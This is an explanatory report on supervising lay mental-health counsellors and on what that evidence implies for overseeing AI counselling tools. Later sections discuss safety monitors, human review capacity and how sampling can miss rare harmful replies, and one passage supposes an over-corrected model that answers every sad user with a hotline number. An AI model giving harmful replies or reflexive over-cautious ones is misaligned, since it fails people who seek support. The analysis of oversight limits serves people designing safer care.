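# Supervision of Delegated Mental Health Care and Its Lessons for AI Counselling Tools

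## Delegated mental health care, supervision and AI counselling tools

Task-sharing (or task-shifting) means giving trained non-specialists work that mental health specialists usually do, and supervising them. In psychological treatment, the non-specialist is often a lay counsellor, a person with no professional mental health qualification who learns to deliver one defined treatment. A supervisor reviews the counsellor's work and can correct, restrict or stop it. Researchers have tested such programmes in randomised trials since at least 2003, mostly in low- and middle-income countries, and much of the case for their safety depends on the supervisor.

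Conversational AI systems now do some of the same work as lay counsellors. In this report, an AI counselling tool is any such system that people use for psychological support, whether or not its maker built it for that. The World Health Organization (WHO) and several American professional associations have called for more clinical oversight of these tools and for "a human in the loop", as Alison Darcy notes in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*. Lay-counsellor programmes have two decades of experience with what a human overseer can and cannot do.

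### Why programmes delegate care

Mental health specialists are scarce, especially in low- and middle-income countries. Those countries have 3.8 mental health workers per 100,000 people, compared with 72.7 in high-income countries, according to Kurniawan, Nova and colleagues (2026) in *Delivering low-intensity psychological interventions in low- and middle-income countries*. Rangel, Brown and colleagues (2025) report in *A guide to selecting psychological interventions that can be delivered by people* that one in 27 people with major depression receives treatment in poorer countries, compared with one in five in richer ones. Even one in five is low, so richer countries have a shortage too.

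Lay delivery is attractive because the training is short. Rangel and colleagues describe ten treatments that helped adults in at least one randomised trial when non-specialists delivered them. Training took between 5 and 12 days, and a course of treatment ran from about 4 to 16 sessions. (Not every later trial of the same treatments repeated the benefit.)

The counsellors include community volunteers, grandmothers who deliver problem-solving therapy in Zimbabwe, and local mothers who support pregnant women and new mothers in India. Kurniawan and colleagues reviewed 28 interview and focus-group studies of such workers and found that the work regularly goes beyond the manual. Counsellors help patients find food or money, step into family quarrels, and in some cases visit a violent husband. A supervisor who checks only whether the counsellor followed the treatment steps will therefore miss a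 fair part of the work.

### One patient's course

A trial in primary care clinics in Goa, India, tested the Healthy Activity Program, a brief treatment for depression. Health workers screened patients with the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression scale that runs from 0 to 27, and the trial admitted people who scored 15 or more. The last question asks about thoughts of death or self-harm, so screening is also the staff's first chance to notice that a patient may be in danger. The Friendship Bench in Zimbabwe instead screens with a 14-item questionnaire in Shona and takes people who score 9 or more, while a Nepalese trial of the Healthy Activity Program relied on a primary care worker's diagnosis.

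She then meets a lay counsellor. Before that counsellor saw any patients, the programme should have tested their competence, meaning their ability to use the treatment's skills, usually in role-play. Once sessions begin, the concern shifts to fidelity, meaning how closely and how well a session follows the intended treatment. A counsellor who performs well in role-play may still drift from the treatment later.

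Between sessions, the counsellor takes the case to supervision, which is typically weekly and in a group. The typical patient in the Goa trial completed six sessions, and patients in Nepal averaged 3.8. With weekly meetings, a supervisor has only a few chances to catch a mistake while the patient is still attending.

If the woman improves, the counsellor closes the treatment, perhaps after repeating the questionnaire. If she gets worse, or says she plans to kill herself, the counsellor should escalate, passing her to someone with more training or authority. Many programmes build this into a stepped-care system, where non-specialists give the first level of help and specialists take the patients who need more. A year on, the Goa treatment had a significant effect on depression but not on suicidal behaviour, as Rangel and colleagues record, so a programme could not rely on the sessions alone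 to protect a suicidal patient.

### What supervisors do

*Supervision of Task-Shared Mental Health Care in Low-Resource Settings* (Kemp, Petersen and colleagues, 2019) describes supervision as a cycle. A senior person or team sets expectations, observes or audits the work, judges whether it meets the expectations, and then gives guidance or takes corrective action. The cycle serves three functions. Quality control protects the counsellor's current patient. Skill development improves the counsellor's work with later patients. Emotional support helps the counsellor cope with work that is often distressing, in communities where counsellor and patient may be neighbours.

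Programmes weight these functions differently, and Kemp and colleagues place them on a spectrum with three broad types.

- Traditional supervision is inspection. An outside supervisor makes a short visit, fills in forms, looks for faults and relies on control and punishment to fix them. In many countries it is an inheritance from colonial administration.
- Supportive supervision is continuous joint problem-solving. It adds self-assessment, assessment by peers and open communication to the checking, and it is what the WHO recommends for task-sharing.
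- Mentorship is a long relationship built on trust, in which the learner helps set the agenda and the aim is a whole career more than one treatment.

The strict end of the spectrum does not seem to be the safest, at least for human counsellors. A supervisor usually learns about a session from the counsellor's own account, and a counsellor who expects punishment has a reason to leave things out. Kemp and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers, managers and clinicians, who described a version of this problem in which counsellors found it hard to speak up in front of specialists of higher social standing, and some programmes turned to peer supervision to get round it. Emotional support is in that sense part of quality control. Without any support, task-sharing can turn into what Kemp and colleagues call "task dumping", in which workers take on more than they can do.

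The informants also complained that specialists are trained as clinicians, not managers, and are not normally paid to supervise. Some specialists resist the idea that lay workers can do the job. Most of the supervision the informants described existed because a trial needed it, often with experts from rich countries taking part by phone, and no one had evaluated any of it independently. The arrangements behind the published results may therefore be better than an ordinary health service can afford. How much supervision itself improves care is a separate empirical question.

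Software changes some parts of supervision more than others. If a service keeps transcripts, supervisors can review sessions without depending on the counsellor's candour. Skill development means changing the model or its instructions. Emotional support has no obvious equivalent for the tool, but the people who read its conversations may well need it.

### Four kinds of AI counselling tool

General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are built for almost any task, and users also turn to them for counselling. Companion apps such as Replika offer an ongoing social relationship. Purpose-built therapy tools such as Therabot aim to improve mental health and usually draw on an established treatment. Researchers tested Therabot in a trial with human monitoring. The fourth kind of tool is linked to a treating clinician, who assigns it to a particular patient and follows what happens.

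These categories describe purpose and responsibility, and tools in the same category can use different technologies. Older chatbots choose from prepared replies, while generative ones write a new reply each time. This makes generative chatbots more natural to talk to, but no one can approve their replies in advance.

The categories also don't sort tools by how much they affect people, since an app sold as company can evidently affect a person's mental health as strongly as one sold as treatment. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) included studies of both ChatGPT and Replika in their review, *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*. Across 14 randomised trials, they found a small average reduction in problems such as depression and anxiety (effect size 0.30, 95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.59). Chatbots that mainly offered social interaction did better than those that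 mainly helped with tasks. But the trials varied so much that the expected effect in a new setting ranged from −0.85 to 1.67, which includes making people considerably worse.

AI counselling tools differ in who can supervise their use. When a tool is linked to a clinician, a named person has a duty to a named patient. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences describes this role for AI used as therapy as that of a licensed clinician who prescribes the tool, monitors whether it works and manages adverse events. Using a tool without a clinician resembles buying medicine over the counter, except that many of these tools have not been formally approved or rigorously tested.

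Estimates of how many people use AI this way depend heavily on how the question is worded. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that one in ten American adults surveyed in February 2026 said they use chatbots for emotional support, including one in five adults under 30. The Next Web (2026) reported from the same survey that only 4% used them for companionship. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, asked a broader question at almost the same time and found that 16% had sought mental health information or advice from AI in the past year. A May poll by Elon University and The Washington Post, reported by Newsday, found 27%, but its category of "personal, emotional or social" queries also included entertainment. The share of American adults who use AI for something close to counselling is probably between 10% and 16%.

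Use is heavier among people with more need and less access to care. In KFF's poll, 30% of uninsured adults had turned to AI for mental health advice, against 14% of the insured. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which almost half of the generative AI users with severe psychological distress turn to it for help. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of American adolescents use chatbots when sad, nervous or stressed, and that most do not tell their parents. Only 42% of the adults in KFF's poll who had used AI for mental health said they followed up with a mental health professional. That figure is based on 234 people, with a margin of error of eight points either way, but it suggests that many users do not see a clinician afterwards.

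There is much less data on the use of each kind of tool. Particle.news' *One-Third of U.S. Adults Now Use AI Chatbots for Health* cites a Rock Health survey which found that most people who seek health information from AI use general chatbots rather than bots from their doctor or insurer. The survey covered health in general, but if mental health is similar, most use happens where no treating clinician can see it.

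### When oversight limits behaviour

Two oversight designs come up often in this field. In a human-in-the-loop design, a person reviews every output or decision. In a human-on-the-loop design, software checks everything, and people review flagged cases, samples and overall performance. Experts disagree about how long AI therapy will need either. In the Academy's collection, the psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman holds that a human must always be in the loop. The law professor Hank Greely would drop the requirement for any use where good evidence shows that AI alone does at least as well. The psychologist Robert Levenson wants to know how often terrible outcomes occur with AI and with human therapists before anyone sets policy. Settling these questions also requires knowing what the human in the loop is able to do.

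A supervisor limits what a counsellor or a tool does to a patient only if the supervisor can see the work, can tell good work from bad, acts in time, has the power to change the outcome, and can do all of this at the volume the service produces. Strength in one of these five conditions does not make up for the absence of another. If any of them fails, oversight tends to become nominal sign-off, meaning formal approval by a person who lacks the information, time, skill or power to change the result.

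Software can store every word of a conversation, but someone still has to search the records for the right things. According to the Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, in ChatGPT's earlier period OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Supervisors of lay counsellors also have trouble seeing the work, because they hear only a summary unless someone records or observes the session.

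Even professionals find it hard to judge responses to serious mental health situations. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses to such situations and agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Agreement may be higher for everyday conversations, but supervisors are needed most for the serious ones.

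How quickly a supervisor needs to step in depends on the harm. A weekly meeting is soon enough to correct a counsellor's clumsy technique, but far too late for a patient who goes home that day with a plan for suicide. Because an AI tool replies within seconds, stopping a bad reply requires either a person who approves replies before they are sent or a safety monitor (software that checks a conversation for danger as it happens). An automated evaluator (a language model that scores finished conversations for quality and safety) can help only later users.

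Supervisors have different degrees of power. The supervisor of a lay counsellor can order more practice, take over a case or withdraw the counsellor. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a small trained team that reviews conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm others, and that can ban accounts. A ban controls access to the product, but it does not help the user or change how the model answers anyone else. A clinician who is listed as an adviser on an app's website but cannot stop a conversation or change the tool has less power than the counsellor's supervisor or the review team.

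When supervisors have too little capacity, the other conditions tend to fail too, because overloaded reviewers skim, and so see less, judge worse and act later. Under task-sharing, one specialist may have to guide dozens of lay workers on top of a full clinical load, as Kemp and colleagues point out. At OpenAI, a tiny group had to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

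### An invented service

Questions about capacity need numbers. Suppose, then, an AI counselling service, wholly invented and modelled on no real company, with these features:

- It handles 10,000 AI conversations a day.
- In 20 of them the user is at serious risk, for example of suicide.
- One conversation in 10,000 contains a seriously harmful reply from the tool, which comes to about one a day.
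- A human reviewer reads 10 conversations an hour for six hours a day, or 60 a day.

Twenty in 10,000 is 0.2%. For comparison, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent. The comparison is rough because users, messages and conversations are different units. The rate would probably be higher on a service advertised to people in distress. The rate of harmful replies is a round number chosen to simplify the arithmetic, not an estimate for any product.

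The one harmful reply may not be in any of the 20 conversations, since a tool can respond very well to a user in danger and still give a terrible answer to someone who shows no sign of danger. In the Elon University poll, reported by Newsday, 15% of people who regularly used AI for personal and emotional chats said that it made them feel less in touch with reality. Harm of that sort can build up without a crisis for a safety monitor to detect.

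## What supervision changes in human counsellors and in AI models

Most trials of supervision test whether it improves counsellors' work, not whether it catches mistakes in time, and the best of them involve professional therapists.

### Trials with professional therapists

*The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy* (Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues, 2025) reviews 32 studies that measured therapists or their patients before and after a period of supervision. The studies covered 1,614 therapists, some in training and some fully qualified, who had on average about nine supervision sessions over three months. Thirteen of the studies had a comparison group and enough data for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies into one estimate. The review excluded studies of lay counsellors, so none of its figures come from task-sharing.

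The trials used different tests of skill, so the meta-analysis converts each result to Hedges' g:

g = c × (average of supervised group − average of comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much scores usually vary between individuals, and c is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for the overestimation of effects in small trials. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.47 means the average supervised therapist did better than about 68% of the comparison group, compared with 50% for a g of 0. The 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If it includes zero, the trials have not ruled out that supervision made no difference.

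| Outcome | Compared with | Comparisons | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists' competence | All controls | 7 | 0.47 | −0.14 to 1.07 |
| | Passive controls | 3 | 0.95 | 0.14 to 1.76 |
| | Other supervision | 4 | 0.12 | −0.54 to 0.78 |
| Bond between therapist and patient | All controls | 8 | 0.52 | −0.24 to 1.27 |
| | Passive controls | 4 | 1.12 | 0.21 to 2.03 |
| | Other supervision | 4 | 0.05 | −0.76 to 0.85 |
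| Patients' symptoms | All controls | 9 | −0.24 | −0.48 to 0.00 |

The overall figure for competence, 0.47, combines two kinds of comparison. Three comparisons tested supervision against a passive control, typically no supervision, and found a large effect. The other four tested one kind of supervision against another, for example live written feedback on a screen that only the therapist can see against a video review afterwards, and found almost no difference. Supervision therefore probably builds skill, and there is little sign that the format matters much. The evidence that it builds skill is limited because it comes from only three trials, and the gap between the two sets of comparisons could still be chance (p = 0.097).

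Very short supervision may be useless. When Schreyer and colleagues dropped the trials with fewer than three supervision sessions, the estimate for competence rose to 0.74 and its interval no longer included zero.

The estimate for patients, −0.24, is weaker. It favours supervision, since a negative value means fewer symptoms. On a depression scale with a standard deviation of five points, it would be a reduction of 1.2 points, with an interval from 2.4 points to zero. Schreyer and colleagues rated the evidence as very low certainty for every outcome in the table. Only three of the 16 randomised trials in the review had a low risk of bias.

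Two of the trials make it doubtful that patients gain because their therapists become more skilled. In one, by Bambling and colleagues (2006), depressed patients of supervised therapists ended with lower depression scores than patients of unsupervised ones, by 0.50 or 0.76 standard deviations depending on the style of supervision. Yet how closely a therapist followed the method had no relation to how much the patient improved. In the other, by Martino and colleagues (2016), the supervision being tested made counsellors better at motivational interviewing, a way of helping people find their own reasons to change, but their patients did not stay off drugs or alcohol for more days than patients of counsellors under ordinary supervision. A programme that measures only its counsellors' skills could therefore miss an improvement in its patients or assume one that did not happen.

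Health care more widely shows a similar gap. *Does clinical supervision of healthcare professionals improve effectiveness of care* (Snowdon, Leggat and Taylor, 2017) found that supervision improved the process of care in 12 of 14 studies, but patients' health in only 3 of 6. The gains in process were most consistent in resuscitation and in African clinics that were introducing treatment guidelines. A defibrillator can record the depth and speed of each chest compression, and a guideline sets out what a nurse should have done. Supervision probably works best when everyone can see what correct performance looks like, which is harder in a conversation about grief.

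### The Washington State trial

A trial in public mental health centres in Washington State tested whether better supervision helps more, using trauma-focused cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment for children and adolescents. The hardest step of the therapy is the trauma narrative, in which the young person talks or writes about what happened. Many clinicians are uncomfortable with this kind of work and leave it out.

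Dorsey, AlRasheed and colleagues (2025), in *A randomized controlled trial testing supervision strategies in community mental health*, first spent a year recording supervision as the centres normally ran it. Supervisors mostly listened supportively, gathered information, taught and made suggestions. Then 48 supervisors and 212 clinicians took part in a randomised phase with two conditions:

- In symptom and fidelity monitoring, the clinician filled in a checklist after each session to record which parts of the treatment it had covered. Software drew a graph of the patient's symptoms, and the supervisor went through both with the clinician.
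- In the other condition, the clinician did all of this and also spent five to ten minutes of each supervision meeting rehearsing a step from a coming session, with feedback from the supervisor.

Each supervisor ran both conditions, with different clinicians. The researchers checked recordings of the supervision meetings and found that supervisors rarely used methods from one condition in the other.

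Coders who did not know a clinician's study condition then listened to therapy sessions. They scored adherence, the part of fidelity that covers whether a session includes the prescribed elements and how thoroughly the clinician delivers them. The analysis included 133 clinicians and 258 young people across the two phases.

Neither condition made a difference on any of six measures. Clinicians delivered the trauma narrative to 64% of patients under usual supervision, 62% with monitoring, and 61% with monitoring and rehearsal. Thoroughness, on a scale from 0 to 6, was 4.24, 4.42 and 4.35, in the same order. The team also ran 24 tests of whether the methods worked better for some clinicians or supervisors than others, and only one result held up: clinicians who were more confident in their own ability gained about half a point in thoroughness.

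Dorsey and colleagues think that usual supervision was too good to improve on. Washington had spent years training both clinicians and supervisors in this treatment, and usual care already met a common threshold for acceptable fidelity. This seems the most likely explanation. In earlier studies of routine care, only 14% to 22% of traumatised young people received any exposure work, the family of techniques that includes the narrative. But clinicians knew they were being recorded, which may have raised adherence in every condition. The usual-supervision year also came before the randomised phase, so only the comparison between the two new methods was randomised.

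The trial therefore suggests that extra techniques add little to a service that already trains and supports its supervisors. Every group had supervision, so the trial did not test the effect of removing it.

The study's 2025 results also do not show whether patients got better. In *Improving practice in community-based settings*, Dorsey, Pullmann and colleagues (2013) planned to measure the young people's symptoms at the start of treatment and after three and six months. The 2025 paper covers only adherence, not competence or symptoms.

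The recordings from the first year did produce one positive finding. Meza, AlRasheed and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical supervision approach predicts evidence-based trauma treatment delivery in children's mental health*, sorted 435 supervision meetings into those where the supervisor mainly listened and supported and those where the supervisor also taught and gave suggestions. Clinicians who had more of the second, more directive kind were more likely to deliver the trauma narrative. The odds ratio was 19.92, with an interval from 1.92 to 196.82, according to APA Division 53's *Supervision and Fidelity* (2026). Because the analysis rests on only 40 clinicians and 49 children, the result is compatible with anything from about a doubling of the odds to a 200-fold increase. The supervision styles also weren't assigned at random. A supervisor may well become more directive because the clinician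 is about to start the narrative, in which case the supervision didn't cause the treatment.

Supervisors also have very little time to change anything. Meza and colleagues estimate that ordinary supervision in American community clinics takes one to two hours a week, or roughly 5 to 12 minutes per patient.

### Why task-sharing trials do not isolate supervision

Lay counsellors have produced good results in many trials, and all of the programmes described so far supervised them. However, a typical trial cannot show how much the supervision contributed, because it compares usual care with a new treatment given by newly trained counsellors under regular supervision. The difference between the groups reflects at least the treatment, the training and the supervision, and statistical analysis cannot separate their effects.

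Every trial in *Lay Counselor Delivery of Trauma-Focused Cognitive Behavioral Therapy (TF-CBT)*, a 2026 review, included ongoing supervision, so the effect of supervision is hard to separate from that of the rest of the programme. In one set of studies, lay counsellors trained for five or six days, practised for two to three weeks, and then met or spoke with local supervisors every week. Experts in the treatment also advised those supervisors weekly. Children's recovery in such a programme would not show whether the experts' calls were essential or made no difference.

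Even a trial with an active comparison group may not show what supervision contributes. A Ugandan trial compared group support psychotherapy for people with HIV and depression with group education about HIV, both led by lay health workers. The therapy did much better. Kasujja, Asiimwe and colleagues (2026) report in *Training and supervision of lay mental health workers in community-based interventions* that the workers who led the therapy had five days of training with role-play, while those who led the education groups had two days of lectures. Both then ran supervised pilot sessions. The trial is good evidence for the programme as a whole, but it doesn't show whether supervision contributed to the result.

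Kasujja and colleagues reviewed 18 studies from East Africa. Supervision ranged from a team member on site every day to weekly WhatsApp messages, and from clinicians overseeing lay workers to lay workers advising each other. Few of the studies did more than describe the supervision, and some studies in other reviews did not even describe it fully. *Feasibility and acceptability of community-based psychosocial interventions delivered by nonspecialists*, a review of care around childbirth, found nine studies that left out details such as how often supervision took place or what it consisted of.

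To isolate the effect of supervision, a trial would have to train every counsellor the same way and then randomly assign some of them to work without it. Ethics committees would reasonably be uneasy about that when the patients are depressed and some may be suicidal. Because supervision seems too important to withhold, researchers don't find out how much it matters. Kemp and colleagues, who firmly favour supervision, still describe its advantage over no supervision as "unclear and understudied" for frontline health workers in general.

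Some of the evidence for supervising lay counsellors is indirect. Programmes without continuing supervision have shown low competence and fidelity, and established services that lost their supervisory support have shrunk considerably within two years. In one training study, the amount of supervision predicted fidelity better than the type of training did. This evidence is not conclusive, because a programme that stops paying for supervision has probably stopped paying for other things too. Together with the trials of professional therapists, it makes a fair case that supervision helps lay counsellors keep their skills, but how much it helps their patients is still unknown.

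### Trials that varied lay counsellors' supervision

Researchers can avoid the ethical problem by comparing two kinds of supervision. In *Using technology to scale-up training and supervision of community health workers*, Rahman, Akhtar and colleagues (2019) did this in Swat, a district in northern Pakistan recovering from armed conflict and floods. They randomised 80 community health workers who were learning to treat depression in pregnant women and new mothers.

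In the conventional group, specialists trained the workers and then supervised them in a group for about two hours a month. In the other group, the workers learned from a tablet application, guided by their usual health-service supervisor. This supervisor, who was not a mental health specialist, then included the treatment in her routine monthly meetings. A psychology graduate supervised the supervisors over Skype, and a specialist supervised the graduate.

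The two groups did about equally well. The researchers scored competence on 16 skills, with a maximum of 48 points and a pass mark of 38. Right after training, the averages were 25.0 with the tablet and 27.3 with the specialists. Three months later they were 44.5 and 43.6, a difference well inside the five-point margin the team had set in advance. Thirty workers in each group took the later test, and 27 passed in the tablet group and 28 in the conventional group. The tablet version cost $117 per worker, and the conventional version cost $170.

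This is encouraging for programmes that cannot find enough specialists, but the trial changed both the training and the supervision, so a strength in one could have masked a weakness in the other. The large improvement in both groups is also hard to interpret. It may have come from supervision, three months of practice, or the change of test, since the first assessment used role-play and the second used a real session.

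The scoring matters more for safety because it left out confidentiality and the management of risk. Rahman and colleagues removed these two items from the original scale because they were more clinical. The trial therefore found that cheaper supervision produced equally skilled counsellors, but it did not test whether they would respond properly to a mother who said she wanted to die.

A trial in Malawi comes closer to isolating the effect of supervision. *Ingredients for success* describes how clinics for long-term illnesses introduced depression care with the help of Friendship Bench counsellors. In some clinics, a trained staff member led the work and supervised colleagues. Other clinics added quarterly visits from clinical experts and ministry staff, who observed the service, checked the paperwork and gave advice. Because only the visits differ, the trial can show what outside supervision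 adds to inside supervision, but not how either arrangement compares with no supervision.

*Co-developed implementation guidelines to maximize acceptability, feasibility, and usability* reports a smaller comparison from Kenya. In it, 29 lay counsellors had supervision by mobile phone without any special guidance, and 30 later counsellors had it with written guidelines. The outcomes were whether counsellors found the arrangement acceptable, feasible and usable. These matter because counsellors who dislike phone supervision will presumably avoid it, but they don't directly measure patients' health. In other programmes, colleagues have taken over part of the specialist's role. In Goa, for example, counsellors rated each other's sessions.

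None of the three studies had a group without supervision.

### Correcting a person and correcting a model

Most of this evidence is about learning. For example, a counsellor hears in supervision that she offered advice too early, and she waits longer with her next patient. In one trial in the Schreyer review, Andersson and colleagues randomised patients instead of therapists, so each therapist discussed some patients in supervision and not others. The patients they discussed did no better than the rest. The researchers suggest, as one possible explanation, that the therapists used what they had learned with all their patients.

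A deployed language model does not pick up lessons in this way. Its replies depend on its weights, which are the numbers that training has set, and on the text in front of it. That text includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and, in some products, stored notes about the user. If someone tells the model that a reply was harmful, the rest of that conversation may go better. The next user still gets the same model with the same fault. For a correction to last, somebody has to change one of three things:

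- A change to the stored notes, or memory, affects one user.
- A change to the system prompt affects everyone who uses that product, and a developer can make it within hours. But models do not follow every instruction reliably, and a long list of special cases can produce conflicts.
- A change to the weights affects everyone who uses the new version. It takes longer, and it can alter behaviour that nobody meant to touch, which is why developers need to test again after an update.

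A clinic that buys an AI counselling tool can rarely change the model's weights and may not control the prompt. Its clinicians can stop a patient from using the tool and report faults to the company, but they otherwise have less influence over it than a supervisor in Zimbabwe has over a volunteer. If the company has no working process for turning clinicians' reports into product changes, clinicians can comment on the tool's work but cannot usefully supervise it.

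The large effect on competence in the meta-analysis (0.95 against passive controls) does not apply to AI, because it measures how much a person improves when an experienced colleague gives feedback. Only the catching and correcting of mistakes could apply to AI, and the trials have studied that part of supervision least.

Human supervision also relies on counsellors to raise the cases they are unsure about, because supervisors have only minutes for each patient. Counsellors overlook problems they lack the training to notice, and some keep quiet in front of a senior specialist. But a counsellor who feels uneasy after a session can raise the case the following week.

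A language model can produce a bad reply that reads as smoothly as a good one. Developers can usefully train or instruct a model to refer uncertain cases to a person, but the referral depends on the same system that writes the reply. If the model has mistaken a veiled suicide threat for a remark about tiredness, it will probably not flag the conversation. A separate safety monitor or automated evaluator can catch some of these cases, provided that it does not make the same mistake, as a second copy of the same model might well do.

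### Faults that every user shares

Human counsellors' mistakes are mostly independent of one another. If a programme has 100 counsellors, and each has a 5% chance of misunderstanding what to do when a patient mentions a store of pills, five of them will misunderstand on average. As long as the errors are independent, the chance that more than 15 will misunderstand is far below one in a thousand. If one AI model with the same 5% chance replaces all 100 counsellors, the average is unchanged, but there is a 5% chance that every patient is exposed to the misunderstanding and a 95% chance that none is.

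Counsellors who learn from the same faulty manual can share a fault, and a model's fault may appear in only some of the conversations where it could, because its replies vary with the user's wording and with the randomness built into most systems. The difference between counsellors and models is still large. In a group of 100 counsellors, somebody may notice that the manual is wrong and say so at the weekly meeting. Copies of a model do not exchange information about faults in this way unless someone designs a process for it.

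Shared faults can also be rare, which makes them hard to find. The invented service described earlier has 10,000 conversations a day, one of which contains a seriously harmful reply. Suppose a single fault causes all of these replies. A reviewer who reads 60 randomly chosen conversations a day has a 0.6% chance of seeing that day's harmful reply. Finding one would take 167 days on average, by which time about 167 users would have received one. Ten reviewers would take about 17 days. Both estimates assume that a reviewer recognises the fault on sight, which is optimistic because clinicians often disagreed about the model responses that OpenAI asked them to judge.

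### Where software is easier to supervise

Once a reviewer finds a fault, the AI model has the advantage, because a developer who corrects the model corrects it for every user. Handling 10,000 conversations a day would take about 2,000 human counsellors at five sessions each, and a supervisor who corrects one counsellor's harmful advice doesn't change what the other 1,999 do. No training course for human counsellors has worked as completely as correcting a model, and the model's correction doesn't wear off or disappear when a worker resigns. Dorsey and colleagues note that between 30% and 60% of clinicians in American community mental health can leave in a year, and much of their supervisors' effort is lost when they do.

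A bad correction to a model, like a good one, reaches all of its users. If a supervisor gives a counsellor poor advice, a few dozen patients may suffer for it. If a clinical adviser persuades a company to make its model more cautious, the model might then answer every user who mentions sadness with a hotline number. Developers should probably test a correction more carefully than a supervisor checks a piece of advice, even though leaving a known fault in place for another week can also harm users.

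Complete transcripts are the other clear advantage. Because all the conversations come from one model, each is evidence about that model. If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen conversations and find no serious error, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. If they instead reviewed three sessions from each of 100 counsellors, they would learn very little about any one counsellor, because someone who makes a serious error in more than half of their sessions could still have three without one.

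That confidence applies only to the version of the model that the reviewers sampled and to users like those in the sample. It also doesn't rule out rare but disastrous errors. To show with the same confidence that an error occurs less than once in 10,000 conversations, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 conversations without finding that error, which would take one person 500 days of work.

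More material to review can even hinder supervision. One trial in the Schreyer review, by Monson and colleagues, added recordings of therapy sessions to supervision and found almost no benefit to patients compared with no supervision. The researchers suspected that listening to the recordings had used up the time for discussing cases. Complete transcripts could use up a clinical reviewer's time in the same way unless software first narrows down what to read.

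AI tools could also let researchers separate the effect of supervision from the rest of the package. A counsellor keeps what she learns under supervision, so researchers cannot see how she would have worked without it. A developer can hold the model and its instructions fixed and change only the oversight. For example, a trial could give two groups of users the same safety monitor, with a target of alerting a clinician within five minutes for one group and within an hour for the other. Both groups would have protection, and any difference in outcomes would be due to the faster response. The trial would need to follow users after the conversation ends, because a transcript can show that a clinician joined in but not whether the user was safe the next morning.

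## Competence tests and limits on tasks before delegation

A supervisor with a few minutes per patient cannot make up for a counsellor who is unfit for the job. Lay-counsellor programmes therefore do much of their safety work before the first session, by testing candidates' competence and limiting the tasks they will take on.

### Selection in Goa

The Goa programme behind the Healthy Activity Program trained its counsellors in two treatments, one for depression and one for harmful drinking. *Improving the scalability of psychological treatments in developing countries* (Singla, Weobong and colleagues, 2014) describes how the programme chose these counsellors. Applicants needed a tenth-grade education and fluency in the local languages, and could not have formal training in a health profession. At interview, each candidate had to counsel a friend in a short role-play.

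| Stage | Test or activity | People |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Response to newspaper and television advertisements | 188 |
| Interview | Questionnaire and short role-play | 128 |
| Training | Three-week workshop | 31 completed it |
| Selection for internship | 150-question exam with an 80% pass mark, plus role-plays | 20 |
| Internship | Four months with real patients, under weekly expert supervision | 19 began |
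| Next stage | Standardised role-plays | 12 passed |

Seven of the 19 interns did not advance, although the programme had already selected them from a larger group using an exam and role-plays. Either some interns had passed the earlier tests without being ready, or work with patients exposed weaknesses that the tests had missed. If the programme had stopped testing at the end of the workshop, it would have kept all seven.

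The drawback of the internship was that patients saw counsellors who had not yet proved themselves, and experts had to supervise every week to make that acceptable. The programme also trained 31 people to get 12 counsellors. Once those 12 had passed, they took turns leading the supervision groups, which gave them more independence, but they never worked unsupervised.

Other programmes used different cut-offs. Kasujja and colleagues report that facilitators in a Ugandan family programme had to score at least 85% on a test of knowledge, skills and attitudes. An Ethiopian programme for people with schizophrenia would have excluded anyone who scored below 40% on its written test, but all ten trainees passed, so the cut-off screened nobody out. The two percentages are hard to compare because the tests differ in difficulty.

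*An evaluation of a combined psychological and parenting intervention for HIV-positive women* (Rochat, Dube and colleagues, 2021) describes South Africa's Insika Yomama trial, for pregnant women with HIV and depression. The counsellors already have two years' experience and then train for six weeks, but none may counsel a patient in the trial until the supervising psychologist has watched them in role-play and judged them competent. The psychologist has good reason to be strict, because he or she will have to supervise whoever passes.

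### How role-play tests score harm

A multiple-choice exam can show that a trainee knows she should ask about suicide, but not that she can bring herself to do it. Many programmes therefore use a role-play scale called ENACT (Enhancing Assessment of Common Therapeutic Factors). An actor plays a patient in a standard way and gives prompts that let the trainee show each skill, while a trained rater scores what the trainee does. Most talking treatments share these skills, which include showing empathy, explaining confidentiality and assessing the risk of harm.

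The original ENACT has 18 items, each scored from 1 to 3. Rahman and colleagues explain that its developers recommend 80% of the maximum as a satisfactory total after training and supervised practice. But high scores on some items can offset a dangerous weakness on another. A trainee who scores 1 on risk of harm and 3 on every other item gets 52 out of 54, or 96%, and passes easily despite possibly not knowing what to do about a suicidal patient.

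The WHO and UNICEF dealt with this problem in EQUIP (Ensuring Quality in Psychological Support), a free online platform of competence tests and training materials. The rater ticks off helpful and harmful behaviours separately. Each skill then gets one of four levels, which *Perspectives on competency-based feedback for training non-specialists to deliver psychological interventions* sets out:

- Level 1: any unhelpful or harmful behaviour.
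- Level 2: no harmful behaviour, but some basic skills missing.
- Level 3: no harmful behaviour and all the basic skills.
- Level 4: all of that and at least one advanced skill.

One harmful act, such as blaming the patient, breaking confidentiality or making promises, puts a trainee at level 1 on the skill being assessed, however warm and attentive the trainee is. A programme can be stricter and treat one skill as essential. *Development of a scoring system for non-specialist ratings of clinical competence* suggests that the top score on ENACT's risk-of-harm item could be a minimum requirement for practice.

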